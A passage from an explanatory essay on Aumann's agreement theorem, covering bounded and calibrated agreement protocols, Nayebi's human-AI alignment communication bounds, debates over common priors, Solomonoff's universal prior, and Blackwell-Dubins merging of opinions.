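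The imitation must be good enough that a referee with unlimited computing power, who sees the true state and the whole transcript, is almost unable to tell whether the speakers were ideal Bayesians or imitators. This standard excludes reasoners who agree by ignoring their evidence. Aaronson claims that such imitation is a good enough way for bounded reasoners to agree honestly, not that it is the only way.

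The procedure requires an enormous amount of computation. Let R be the maximum number of messages, 2/(δε²). Errors compound from one level of the tree to the next, and to keep them under control K has to be roughly some number raised to the power R². The tree has about K^R points, so its size is roughly that same number raised to the power R³, which is 8/(δ³ε⁶). For ε = δ = 1/2, the conversation takes at most 16 messages, but the procedure needs more than 2^36,864 imagined states and evaluations, a number with over 11,000 digits. This would guarantee only that the two estimates were within 1/2 of each other at least half the time.

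Aaronson has two replies. First, the computation needed, though huge, doesn't depend on how much the reasoners know, and computer scientists have often found practical methods for a problem after finding an impractical one. He conjectures that 1/(δ³ε⁶) could be reduced to 1/(δ²ε⁴) or even 1/(δε²). Second, he has assumed very little about the reasoners. They can't directly imagine states that fit what the other person has just said, so they generate a vast number of states and keep the few that fit. Real people presumably have some ability to imagine fitting states directly, because they have had conversations before.

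These are fair points, but they don't provide a practical method. Even with an exponent of 1/(δε²), the computation required would grow very quickly as people sought closer agreement. However, 2^36,864 is an upper bound on the computation one procedure needs, so it doesn't show that bounded reasoners need anything like that much.

### Calibration in place of rationality

*Tractable Agreement Protocols*, by Natalie Collina and three colleagues, avoids this difficulty by not requiring anyone to imitate an ideal Bayesian. In its main example, a doctor and a predictive model assess a new patient each day. The model has been trained on far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor notices things that are hard to encode, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The model gives a probability, the doctor replies with hers, and they continue until the two are close. Both then receive the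 patient's actual outcome.

Neither the model nor the doctor needs a prior, but each must meet a condition called conversation calibration. For example, on the days when the model gave a probability of 0.6 in a given round and the doctor replied with 0.8, the predicted event must have happened 80% of the time. The doctor's replies must match the event's frequency in the same way for every other pair of numbers, and the model must meet the same condition when it replies to her.

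An ideal Bayesian with a correct prior would be calibrated given everything said so far, but nobody could check that from experience because long conversations rarely repeat. Conversation calibration only requires being calibrated given the last two numbers stated. If both parties round to the nearest tenth, there are just 121 possible pairs in each round, so an auditor with enough past cases could test it.

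Calibration leads to agreement for much the same reason as in Aaronson's proof. On the days in the example, the model's 0.6 has an average squared error of 0.20, and the doctor's 0.8 has an average squared error of 0.16. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the gap between the two predictions. So in each round where the two are more than ε apart on at least a fraction δ of all days, the average squared error falls by more than δε². Since the error can't fall below zero, if there are enough days, the doctor and the model will come within ε of each other on all but a fraction δ of them after at most 1/(δε²) rounds. This is the same bound as Aaronson's, but it relies on a record of outcomes instead of a common prior.

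The record also guarantees that, on the days when the model and the doctor agree in time, their final predictions have a lower average squared error than the first predictions of either. Longer conversations bring larger improvements. Because the guarantee is only about averages, the doctor's replies could still move the model away from a correct prediction on any particular day.

The parties can also agree on what to do without exchanging probabilities. The doctor names the treatment she thinks best, the model outputs its own choice, and they stop when each choice is nearly as good as the other by both parties' estimates. The bound is then 1/(δε) rounds, where ε is how much worse a treatment may be. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is 100 rounds, regardless of how many possible outcomes the treatments have.

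The paper includes an efficient way to turn any predictive model into one that stays approximately calibrated, whoever it talks to. There is no such procedure for the doctor, but we can check from her record whether she meets the condition. The larger obstacle for hard questions is the need for many cases with known outcomes. A person and a superintelligence could build up a record on weather or elections. But whether life exists beyond Earth is a single unsettled question, and calibration about elections doesn't guarantee calibration about that.

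Being more accurate than either party was at the start is also a fairly low bar, since the two might have done much better by pooling their data. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) identify conditions under which exchanging predictions leads to final predictions as accurate as those of the best model of a chosen type that could use both parties' data. The main condition is that whenever a model of this type would be more accurate than a constant guess, some model using only one party's data would be too, even if only slightly.

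Each party also has to make predictions that its own models couldn't have improved on, even among only the days that share a given pair of successive predictions. If both requirements hold, the parties will over time be about as accurate as the best benchmark model, without ever seeing each other's data.

One possible benchmark for the accuracy of an agreement is the best weighted sum of everything the two parties observe. If ideal Bayesians share a correct prior, then once they agree, their estimate is at least as accurate as that sum, whatever the prior is. Earlier guarantees, such as the one for evidence that consists of substitutes, depended on the prior. The new guarantee is weak when no weighted sum predicts well. For example, no weighted sum of two fair coins is better than a constant guess of 1/2 at predicting whether they match, so the people holding the coins gain nothing from the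 guarantee.

### Many agents, many tasks and no common prior

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies N agents, some human and some AI, that have to agree about M tasks. A task is a number to estimate, such as how helpful or harmful a response would be. The agents know each other's partitions, but each may have a different prior. Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, intends this as a model of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human intentions and values.

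The amount of communication and computation needed depends heavily on D, the number of possible states in a task. If 30 yes-or-no features describe a situation, D is 2^30, or about a billion. With 300 features, D is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A large D makes agreement harder because the parties have to compare and reconcile their priors, and a prior over a billion states is a list of a billion probabilities. Reporting a single state takes only about thirty bits, one for each of thirty yes-or-no features.

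Nayebi proves several bounds, some of which also depend on the prior distance, ν. For two agents, ν is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each state. The last column of the table gives the bounds for two agents and two tasks with thirty features each, if ν = 0.5 and ε = δ = 0.1. These figures ignore constant factors, so only their rough size matters.

| What the bound covers | Formula | Example |
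|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any method of communication | MN² log(1/ε) bits | 27 bits |
| Minimum if the agents' beliefs don't end up further apart than they began | MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) bits | 31 bits |
| Minimum if the agents first construct a common prior, and each bit shifts the odds by a limited factor | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits | 4.3 billion bits |
| Enough for Nayebi's own procedure | MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages | 8.6 billion messages |

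The number of bits needed jumps from 31 to billions only when the agents have to construct a common prior first. The minimum for any method doesn't depend on D, but it grows with the number of tasks and the square of the number of agents. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values would be intractable, so developers should settle on a short list. That is sensible advice if the values are numerous and unrelated. But the minimum is a worst-case result, which means that some sets of tasks need this much communication, not that all do. Agreeing on one real moral question may well make the next one easier.

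For agents with limited computation, Nayebi extends Aaronson's trees of imagined states and lets humans take longer than AIs over each step. His procedure takes time exponential in D. Even for two agents with a common prior, one task and ε = δ = 1/2, his formula gives about 10^(10^13.28) steps of imagining or evaluating a state. Aaronson's figure for essentially the same case is far smaller, at 2^36,864, or about 10^11,097. Nayebi's formula covers any number of agents and is very loose for two. Both figures are upper bounds, so the smaller one is the better guide.

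Nayebi also proves a lower bound for methods that use these trees. He constructs two priors that differ by only about e^(−D) and shows that the agents would have to imagine on the order of e^D states before they began to talk. For most questions, a difference that small would almost never move anyone's estimate by as much as ε, but it could matter if the rare state in which the priors differ is a catastrophe. Nayebi concludes that people overseeing AI should concentrate on the most dangerous situations instead of covering all situations evenly.

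Nayebi's conclusions sound much more pessimistic than Aaronson's, but the two do not contradict each other. Aaronson's bound on messages is for agents who already share a prior and have one question to settle. Nayebi also counts the messages needed to reach a common prior, and multiplies by the number of tasks. Once his agents have a common prior, he uses Aaronson's result for the rest of the conversation, and the number of messages needed from then on doesn't depend on D. Their conclusions about computation hardly differ. Aaronson's positive result was that the computation needed doesn't grow with the amount people know, but he admitted that his procedure was impractical.

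### Can talking produce a common prior?

In Nayebi's procedure, the agents exchange estimates until a computation finds a single prior that could have led to all their current posteriors. Then they all adopt that prior. Whether adopting it changes any agent's beliefs depends on the agents' evidence.

Adopting a common prior is sometimes just a convention that changes no one's credences. Suppose there are three states. Alice can't tell state 1 from state 2, and Bob can't tell state 2 from state 3. Her prior gives the three states probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, while his gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. When Alice is unsure between states 1 and 2, she thinks them equally likely, and when Bob is unsure between states 2 and 3, he thinks state 2 twice as likely. A common prior of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 would give both of them the posteriors they already have. If they adopt it, their credences now and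 after any later message will be the same as they would have been with their original priors.

Now suppose there are only two states and neither person has any evidence. Alice gives state 1 a probability of 0.9, and Bob gives it 0.1. Each would announce the same number in either state, so the announcements don't help them learn which state is true. They could repeat their numbers forever without either of them changing their probability. No single prior could have produced both posteriors, so the computation would never find one.

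Nayebi's proof relies on the claim that agents who still disagree will, within a limited number of messages, learn something that splits one of their groups. That holds for agents with a common prior, but it appears to fail in this example. If so, his theorem needs either a further condition on what the agents can learn or agents who are willing to adopt a prior that does not fit their posteriors.

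To agree in the two-state case, at least one of Alice and Bob would have to change their credence without having learned anything about the state. Bayes' rule doesn't require that, so an ideal Bayesian wouldn't do it. They might have good practical reasons to agree to act on 0.5, for example if they had to place a joint bet, but they would still believe different things. Reason would require one of them to change their credence only if that person's prior were flawed.

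Aaronson returned to the theorem in a June 2026 post, *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*. A reader asked whether two people who had read Aaronson's paper could follow its steps and agree on the chance of rain. He replied that they could certainly try, but left open how often people meet the theorem's conditions.

Olli Järviniemi has made a card game for two cooperating players, with a website that works out how ideal Bayesians would have played. The game comes closer to the ideal Bayesian setting than most conversations do, because a shuffled deck of 52 cards gives both players an obvious common prior, which people arguing about economics don't have.

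The post also announced that Scott Kominers of Harvard and a group at the company Axiom Math have written a proof of Aumann's theorem in Lean, a proof-checking program. A third reader, Michael Frank Martin, argued that the Lean proof shows the theorem needs less than a common prior. Aaronson was unsure what the Lean proof had revealed that people didn't already know.

Martin's mathematical point is correct. Aumann's proof uses the common prior only once, to give Alice and Bob the same probability for the event given S, the set of states the ant can reach. So Alice and Bob must agree if their priors match on that one conditional probability, even if the priors differ everywhere else.

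Even if their priors cover a billion states, two people need to match on only one number to agree on one question. But they can't tell in advance which number, because S depends on what they have seen and on how the conversation goes. To be sure of always agreeing, they would need priors that match for every set of states a conversation might leave them in.

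## Is there one prior that every rational reasoner should start from?

Nobody has found an argument that picks out a single prior for every rational reasoner. But there are serious arguments that some differences between priors are unreasonable, even when each prior is coherent. If these arguments are right, Alice and Bob, who had no evidence and assigned probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the same state, may both need to correct their priors.

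### The case for a common prior

Economists often call the assumption of a common prior the Harsanyi doctrine, after John Harsanyi. As Aumann reports, Harsanyi argued in 1968 that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, allows "information" to include experience, upbringing and even genetic makeup. The common prior is then what a person would believe before learning which genes and parents they had.

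In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) give a more practical reason. We would be disturbed to learn that a juror's verdict depended on a personal trait unrelated to the crime, because we would have no reason to think the trait made the verdict more accurate.

They also argue from what we expect of a single person. Suppose Mary gives a claim a credence of 0.9 on Monday and 0.1 on Tuesday, having learned and forgotten nothing. If her prior could change overnight, this would be rational, and so would almost any other series of statements. Most people therefore think Mary should keep one prior throughout her life. But if the reason is that Monday's Mary caused Tuesday's Mary, the same reasoning applies to parents and children, because parents cause their children. Since all humans descend from a common ancestor, they should then all have the same prior.

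Most people would rather say that people can have different priors from the moment they are conceived. Cowen and Hanson reply that a person can form detailed opinions on far more topics than there are bits in human DNA, so genes can't supply most of those opinions. But genes might give people a general belief that they reason better than others, and that belief alone could produce endless disagreement. For example, John and Mary might both glimpse a car speeding away. Their moods and recent thoughts give them different first impressions, and each trusts their own more because each believes they are the better judge.

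John may even accept that if he had been Mary, he would have thought Mary the better judge. Cowen and Hanson object that John's accuracy can depend on his eyesight or his education, but not on the fact that he is the one called "I". They add that people readily criticise this kind of bias in others, for example when a judge won't step aside from a case in which he has an interest. In a survey they cite, almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field. Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that most disagreements are dishonest, in the sense that people break standards they hold everyone else to. This conclusion is weaker than Harsanyi's, because someone who allowed everybody a self-favouring prior would not be dishonest in this sense.

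### Disputes about where priors come from

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, tries to derive a common prior from the consistency of one reasoner's own beliefs. In the usual models, everybody knows everybody's prior, so nobody can wonder how they came to have theirs. Hanson adds an imaginary earlier stage at which a reasoner doesn't yet know which prior it will get. Its credences at that stage, about both the world and how priors are assigned, are its pre-prior. The pre-prior represents what the reasoner now thinks about the process that formed it. For example, a person's pre-prior might include an equal chance of inheriting a gene for optimism from their mother or one for pessimism from their father.

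Hanson then requires that a reasoner's prior fit its pre-prior. If q is the pre-prior and p is the prior the reasoner actually got, then for every event E,

q(E | I got p, and the others got their priors) = p(E).

He calls this condition pre-rationality. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a forum essay on the paper, explains that a reasoner should treat the details of its own creation like any other evidence.

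It follows that a reasoner can accept that its prior might have been different only if the events in question would then have been more or less likely. Humans might have evolved to be more pessimistic in a harsher environment, which meets this condition because pessimism would have been more accurate there. The optimism gene doesn't meet it, because a child inherits the gene by chance, and the chance is no higher when optimism is justified.

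Two copies of an AI make a clearer example than Hanson's main one, a pair of astronomers who disagree about the size of the universe. Suppose a company trains the same network twice on the same data and changes only the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the order in which it receives the data. Copy A ends up with a credence of 0.7 that a certain planet has life, and copy B ends up with 0.4.

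1. Given that I got 0.7 and B got 0.4, my pre-prior must make life 0.7 likely.
2. Given that I got 0.4 and B got 0.7, it must make life 0.4 likely.
3. The seeds came from a random number generator, which could just as easily have given me B's seed and B mine. It has no connection with the planet, so life must be equally likely in both cases.

These three statements can't all be true. To avoid the contradiction, copy A would have to believe that its seed was linked to life on a distant planet, and that B's seed added no information about the planet beyond what A's seed already gave. B faces the same problem, so neither copy can reasonably favour its own prior.

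The condition doesn't determine what they should believe instead. They could split the difference at 0.55, or the company could train a thousand more copies and average their credences, but the average would still depend on the design and data that all the copies share. Copy A might also turn out to be the better forecaster, if its seed happened to make its training more successful. Both copies should then give A's credence more weight, because A's record on settled questions is evidence that B can use too.

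One might object that no pre-prior could include knowledge of genes or seeds, because people learn about genes, and AIs about seeds, only after they exist. Hanson answers by adding the same background knowledge to both sides of the equation, which leaves the results unchanged.

The argument has less force for a human and a superintelligence. Copy A can easily imagine having had B's seed, but a human would find it much harder to imagine that evolution might have given her the AI's prior. She may also think that one of the processes that gave them their priors is better at producing accurate beliefs. Hanson's result then implies that if their priors differ, they must also disagree about how those priors arose. They could share evidence about this, since it is partly a scientific question. But they might still disagree if their pre-priors differ, which Hanson's assumptions allow.

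*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls the argument "not clearly right" but worth careful thought. The argument has had little scrutiny in print. Hanson's blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* reports only 17 citations in the twelve years after the argument was published.

### The case against

Economists let people have different tastes without asking anyone to justify them. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists don't treat probabilities the same way. In the standard theory, due to Leonard Savage, one infers each person's values and probabilities together from that person's own choices.

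Cowen and Hanson mention the possible reply that choices alone can't distinguish beliefs from values. Suppose Mary will pay up to $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it rains. Her credence in rain may be 0.3, or it may be 0.5 if an extra dollar is worth only three-sevenths as much to her on a rainy day as on a dry one. Economists could therefore assign everybody the same prior and attribute all remaining differences to values. But the common prior would then be just a convention for describing people's choices, and two people who sincerely gave different chances of rain would still disagree.

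Morris also argues from experience, in a passage quoted in Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. He says that people with a common prior could not publicly disagree about anything, yet apparently rational people do so all the time, so the common prior assumption must miss something important. Aumann had considered this argument in his original paper and found it inconclusive, because two people may respect each other's intelligence and still suspect each other of systematic bias.

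The philosopher Lederman argues that even perfectly rational people with a common prior can openly disagree if they aren't sure that they have one. Suppose Alice and Bob both start at 0.5 on some question. Alice then sees evidence that moves her to 0.8, and she tells Bob only that number. Bob, who has seen no evidence, thinks it equally likely that she saw such evidence or that she saw nothing and started from an odd prior of 0.8. He therefore moves to 0.65, the average of 0.5 and 0.8. Alice knows that Bob has no evidence, so she stays at 0.8. They can repeat these numbers forever, even though they started from the same prior. A person talking to a superintelligence could easily be in Bob's position, since she would have no simple way to find out what prior it started from.

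Faruk Gul's *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998) questions whether the common prior assumption means anything. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, explains the dilemma. If a prior is what somebody believed at an actual earlier time, there is no reason why two people's priors should have been identical. If there was no such time, people have only their present beliefs, including beliefs about one another's beliefs, and the prior is just a notation for summarising them. It is then unclear what it would mean for rationality to require everyone to have the same prior.

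According to Hédoin, Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical, as situations in an axiomatic theory often are. Aumann proved that if people with the same information always have the same probabilities, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule, then they have a common prior. Hédoin objects that the first condition just restates the common prior assumption, which seems right. The proof clarifies what the assumption amounts to, but gives no reason to accept it to anyone who thinks that two people with the same information can rationally differ.

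Aaronson calls the assumption of a shared prior "fundamentally misguided". He writes that a Sunday school teacher is partly giving five-year-olds their priors, and that the children are not updating a shared prior over possible religions. He thinks the assumption doesn't help us understand disagreement, though he accepts that an idealisation can be useful even when it is false of real people.

One of his reasons concerns identity over time. He asks whether you are the same person you were at two months old, and if not, why you should have to update that baby's prior. This argument faces the difficulty that Cowen and Hanson raised about Mary. If people needn't keep the same prior over time, it is hard to see what would be wrong with her credence on Tuesday.

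His other reason is that nothing seems able to determine what the common prior is. Human genes can't, because a prior that covers every possibility must give some probability to having the experiences of a five-legged extraterrestrial, and the extraterrestrial's prior must give some to having human experiences. Before either knew which of them it would be, they would have no reason to think differently, so they ought to share a prior too. The same goes for beings in a universe with different physical laws, so the common prior would have to be independent of the entire physical world.

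Aaronson suggests instead that a prior is part of what makes someone the person they are. Shakespeare's Caesar goes out on the Ides of March because he believes he is in no particular danger. In Aaronson's view, this belief comes from Caesar's prior, not from weighing evidence, and if Caesar gave his own death a high prior probability, he would no longer be Caesar. Alice may be able to calculate what she would believe with Bob's prior without coming to believe it herself.

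The example does more to explain why someone might keep a prior than to show that keeping it is rational, since Caesar was murdered that day. Aaronson says the word "rational" would be meaningless if every prior were rational for the person who holds it. He therefore needs to explain which priors are acceptable, and he doesn't. He also doesn't give the two AI copies a convincing reply to Hanson. Copy A could insist that 0.7 is part of what makes it copy A, but it would still have to admit that the number came from a random number generator.

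### Can mathematics supply the prior?

If a formula fixed the right prior, everyone could use it, and it would answer Aaronson's question about what determines the common prior. According to Hédoin, Harsanyi proposed criteria for such a prior, including simplicity and the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that one has no reason to distinguish. But the probabilities that indifference assigns depend on how one lists the possibilities. The probability that a planet has life is 1/2 if the possibilities are "life" and "no life", but 2/3 if they are "no life", "only microbes" and "complex life".

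Simplicity has a more ambitious mathematical form, the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. In this approach, each hypothesis is a computer program that predicts what a reasoner will observe. Imagine writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit, heads for 1 and tails for 0. The chance of producing one particular program of L bits is 2^(−L). A hypothesis's prior probability is the total chance of producing any program that makes its predictions. (Solomonoff's method has to use programs that signal their own end, so that these chances add up to no more than 1.)

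Short programs make up most of the total. A program that prints a thousand 1s might take 50 bits, while a program that prints a particular patternless string of a thousand digits has to include nearly the whole string. After seeing several hundred 1s in a row, a reasoner with this prior would confidently expect another. The prior is called universal because it covers every pattern that a computer could generate.

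However, the length of a program depends on the programming language. Suppose that in some ordinary language a favourite hypothesis takes 100 bits and its rival takes 50. If we count only the shortest program for each, the rival's prior probability is higher by a factor of 2^50, or about a quadrillion. But we can invent a new language in which the single digit 1 is a complete program for the favourite, and every other program is a 0 followed by an ordinary program. The new language can still express everything the old one could, but the favourite now takes 1 bit and the rival takes 51, so the favourite's prior probability is higher by a factor of 2^50. Changing the language has changed the odds by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

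This effect has a limit. Any program will run in another language if one puts a translator in front of it, so switching languages adds at most the translator's length to any hypothesis. The odds between two hypotheses can therefore change by at most a factor of 2 to the power of the combined length, in bits, of the two translators, one for each direction. If translation takes about 100 bits in one direction and hardly any in the other, as in the example, the limit is about 2^100. If it takes 100 bits each way, the limit is 2^200.

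The limit doesn't grow as evidence arrives, so enough evidence of the right kind can overcome it. The astronomer's gas was four times as likely on a planet with life as on one without. She would need fifty independent findings of that strength to cancel a factor of 2^100. If a question has only one or two such findings, two reasoners who both follow Solomonoff's method could still give nearly opposite answers because they chose different languages.

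Requiring the simplest language may not settle which one to use. To say which of two languages is simpler, we need to describe both in a third, and the result may depend on which third language we choose. The invented language looks contrived, but so does the old one when judged by the new, because the old language needs 100 bits for a hypothesis that takes 1 bit in the new one.

Aaronson has two further objections to a closely related prior, advocated by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that counts only the shortest program. First, our experiences seem much more complicated than this prior would lead us to expect, and its supporters have to say without evidence that the complexity is an illusion. They can at least point out that short programs sometimes produce output that looks patternless, such as the digits of pi. Second, Aaronson asks why we should measure simplicity by a program's length and ignore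 its running time.

Nobody can calculate the universal prior exactly, because no general method can tell which programs will eventually produce an output and which will run forever. A superintelligence would have to approximate it, perhaps by leaving out programs that exceed a time limit it chooses. A human and a superintelligence with different time limits would in effect have different priors, even if they used the same programming language.

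The answer to a question about society can depend on other people's priors. Suppose Ann wants to know whether there will be a run on a bank. That depends on what Bob and the other customers expect, and their expectations depend on their priors. Hédoin argues that even if Ann knows a formula for choosing priors, she should rely on it here only if she thinks the others use it too. He mentions the economist Herbert Gintis's proposal that common priors come from a common culture. That might explain why people in one community often expect the same things of each other, but it doesn't make the common prior a requirement of rationality.

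### Where people and AI systems get their priors

An ideal Bayesian has whatever prior we imagine it to have, but people get theirs from evolution and upbringing. Evolution favours beliefs that help people survive and have children, even when they're inaccurate. Someone who often mistakes sticks for snakes may live longer than someone who occasionally mistakes a snake for a stick. Hanson notes that researchers disagree about whether genes influence general attitudes such as optimism. Children also copy the adults around them, and he sees little reason to think some children are better than others at choosing the most accurate adults to copy.

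In an AI system, the architecture has some of the same effects as genes. Engineers often build image-recognition networks to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. This design builds in the assumption, before the network sees any data, that a cat looks the same in the left corner as in the right. Training then adjusts the network's weights. A language model first learns to predict human writing, including common false claims. Developers then usually train it further towards answers that human or automated graders prefer.

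What counts as a trained model's prior depends on which evidence we have in mind. Relative to the training data, the prior would be the untrained network's tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. Relative to a question a user types today, it would be everything training has left in the weights. Likewise, a woman's schooling is evidence relative to the beliefs she had as a baby, but part of her prior when she reads tomorrow's newspaper.

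For a language model we can make the second sense exact. The model gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, a word or part of a word), so by multiplication it gives a probability to every possible text. After it reads a prompt,

P(continuation | prompt) = P(prompt followed by continuation) / P(prompt).

This is how an ideal Bayesian would update on having seen the prompt, so the model has a coherent prior over texts. But a prior over texts isn't a prior over facts about the world. A model might give "yes" a probability of 0.7 after the question "Does this planet have life?" and 0.5 after "Is this planet lifeless?" These numbers would be incoherent as credences, but they are coherent as probabilities of texts, because they concern what follows two different questions. Whether such numbers express beliefs at all is a separate question.

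AI systems have an actual stage before any information arrives, which Gul found missing in people. Engineers can save the untrained network and examine it, but its output is close to random and it has no credences about anything. The usual training methods repeatedly adjust the weights to reduce errors, which doesn't follow Bayes' rule. So even if two models began as the same network, we can't treat their later disagreements as the result of updating one prior on different evidence, as Aumann's theorem would require.

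A model trained on human writing absorbs much of human culture, so its starting assumptions are probably much closer to a person's than an extraterrestrial's would be. That should make agreement easier, but it might also mean that they share the same mistakes. Neither evolution nor training could reward the right answer to a question that is still open, such as whether there is life on a distant planet, because nothing in either process depended on the answer. By Hanson's standard, neither the person nor the model could then justify favouring their own prior by citing its origin.

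## Does shared evidence bring reasoners with different priors together?

When reasoners with different priors see the same long run of evidence, they usually come to make the same predictions about what they will see next, as long as neither has ruled out something the other thinks possible. But they can make identical predictions forever and still disagree about the question they wanted to answer.

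### The merging of opinions

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the central theorem on reasoners who have different priors and the same evidence. It is a counterpart to Aumann's theorem, which is about reasoners who have the same prior and different evidence.

Suppose two ideal Bayesians watch the same endless series of observations, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. Call their probabilities Q and P. If every event that has a positive probability under Q also has a positive probability under P, then, with probability 1 according to Q,

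sup |Q(E | x₁, …, xₙ) − P(E | x₁, …, xₙ)| → 0 as n → ∞.

Here E can be any event in the series, including one that depends on the whole infinite future, and "sup" means the largest gap over all these events. So the first reasoner is certain that their predictions about everything they have yet to observe will converge. Statisticians call this the merging of opinions.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, uses a coin of unknown bias as its example. A sceptic starts out as if she had already seen one head and eight tails, and an optimist as if he had seen eight heads and one tail. After n tosses with k heads, their probabilities for heads on the next toss are

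sceptic: (k + 1) / (n + 9), optimist: (k + 8) / (n + 9).

The two reasoners' estimates of the probability of heads begin at 0.11 and 0.89. They move to 0.37 and 0.74 if 6 of the first 10 tosses land heads, and to 0.645 and 0.652 if 650 of the first 1,000 do. After n tosses, the gap between the estimates is 7/(n + 9) however many land heads, so it shrinks from 0.37 after 10 tosses to 0.007 after 1,000.

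The proof uses the probability that the first reasoner gave in advance to everything observed so far, divided by the probability that the second gave it. Whenever the two make different predictions, the next observation changes this ratio. Under the theorem's condition, the ratio settles to a positive number, which it couldn't do if their predictions stayed far apart. For a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, the sceptic's probability for the record of tosses ends up about 1/76 of the optimist's. The optimist predicted the record much better, but almost all of his advantage comes from the early tosses.

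The condition can hold for one reasoner and not the other. Suppose a superintelligence takes seriously every hypothesis that a person does, along with many that have never occurred to her. If both were coherent, she would be certain that their predictions would merge, but the superintelligence would not be certain, because it would give some probability to a world that she had ruled out.

*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary. A reasoner can meet it by spreading their prior over a list of hypotheses, with some positive weight on each. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that such a reasoner will merge with the truth if the truth is on the list. Two users of the universal prior with different programming languages should therefore eventually make the same predictions in any world whose pattern a computer could generate.

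Bayesians often cite merging when critics complain that they can choose any prior they like. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) defends this reply but calls the condition for merging substantive, because the reasoners have to share some basic assumptions about how their observations arise.

### Slow merging and closed minds

The theorem doesn't specify how fast opinions converge. After 1,000 tosses the sceptic and the optimist nearly agree about the next toss, but they still disagree about the long run. If 650 tosses landed heads, the sceptic gives a probability of about 0.37 that the coin's long-run share of heads is above 65%, and the optimist gives about 0.56. The largest gap between their probabilities for any event shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of tosses, so they would need roughly 340,000 tosses to bring it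 down to 0.01.

The gap takes much longer to close for some coins. QuantEcon simulated 80 coins with biases drawn from the sceptic's prior, and after 2,000 tosses the largest gap still averaged 0.30. It closed most slowly for coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, because the optimist had given such coins almost no weight. An observation also doesn't have to narrow the gap. In another of the lecture's examples, the largest gap starts at 0.20, and both reasoners expect the first observation to widen it.

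Shared evidence is also not guaranteed to bring together people who have ruled out different hypotheses. If one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain that it does so 75% of the time, no record of tosses will move either of them, although each is coherent. But if the first person gave the 75% hypothesis even a one-in-a-million prior and it was true, about 32 tosses would typically be enough for her to consider the two hypotheses equally likely.

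People can also rule out different things without noticing, because the condition covers infinite series as well as finite records. Suppose two forecasters expect a daily measurement to vary around an average with the same spread, but one thinks the average is always 0 and the other thinks it is 2/√m on day m. Their forecasts for day 10,000 differ by only 0.02, and neither rules out any finite record. Yet one gives probability 1 to some events in the infinite future that the other gives probability 0, and this never changes. If the second forecaster's average were 2/m instead, their opinions would merge completely.

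The forecasters' disagreement doesn't matter for most purposes, because their predictions for any particular day keep getting closer. *Compatible Measures and Merging* identifies many such cases, where predictions about the near future become close even though the Blackwell–Dubins condition fails.

Reasoners can also come to agree with each other without reaching the truth. Suppose a trickster has two coins, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that does so 75% of the time, and secretly picks one at random before each toss. Two onlookers are sure that he chose one coin at the start and kept it. In the long run 52.5% of tosses land heads, which fits the 30% coin slightly better than the 75% coin. Both onlookers eventually become almost certain of the 30% coin, whatever their priors were, and they go on expecting 30% heads while more than half the tosses land heads.

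### Priors that never find the truth

The onlookers failed because they had ruled out the truth. But *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) describes priors that fail to converge on the truth even though they give positive probability to every neighbourhood of it, however small.

With a coin or an ordinary die, enough throws will lead a Bayesian to the true probabilities if the prior gives positive weight to every region around them. This can fail with an infinite die, which has a face for every whole number. In an example Freedman constructed in 1963, the true probabilities fall by a constant factor from each face to the next, and the prior meets the same condition. Yet as the throws accumulate, the Bayesian becomes more and more certain of a different factor.

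This can happen because two hypotheses about an infinite die count as close if they nearly agree on, for example, the first thousand faces, even if they differ wildly about the rest. A prior can therefore give plenty of weight to hypotheses that are close to the truth but all badly wrong about high numbers. When high numbers eventually come up, those hypotheses lose weight to a worse one that gave those numbers a higher probability.

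A Bayesian whose beliefs will never converge on the truth would get no warning of this. Joseph Doob proved in 1948 that every Bayesian can be certain, before seeing any evidence, that their beliefs will converge on the truth. The exceptions have a total probability of zero under that person's own prior, but they may have a high probability under someone else's.

Freedman also proved that for most combinations of a prior and a truth about the infinite die, the posterior fails to settle on the truth. "Most" is meant here in a technical, topological sense, which doesn't imply that the priors people actually choose usually fail. Bayesians had responded to the 1963 example by saying that nobody would use a prior like that.

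Diaconis and Freedman responded with an example using a prior that a practising Bayesian had recommended. Someone measures a quantity many times, with errors that are equally likely to be too high or too low but otherwise follow an unknown pattern. The prior covers both the quantity and the pattern of errors. For certain patterns with three peaks, the Bayesian's estimate never settles and keeps jumping between a value that is too high and another that is too low by the same amount. Averaging the measurements would have given the right answer.

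These failures affect agreement as well as accuracy. Diaconis and Freedman proved that, under mild conditions, a reasoner's beliefs will converge on the truth, whatever it is, exactly when people with any other prior can be sure that their predictions will merge with that reasoner's. This sense of merging is somewhat weaker than Blackwell and Dubins's. Diaconis and Freedman conclude that in problems with very many unknowns, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

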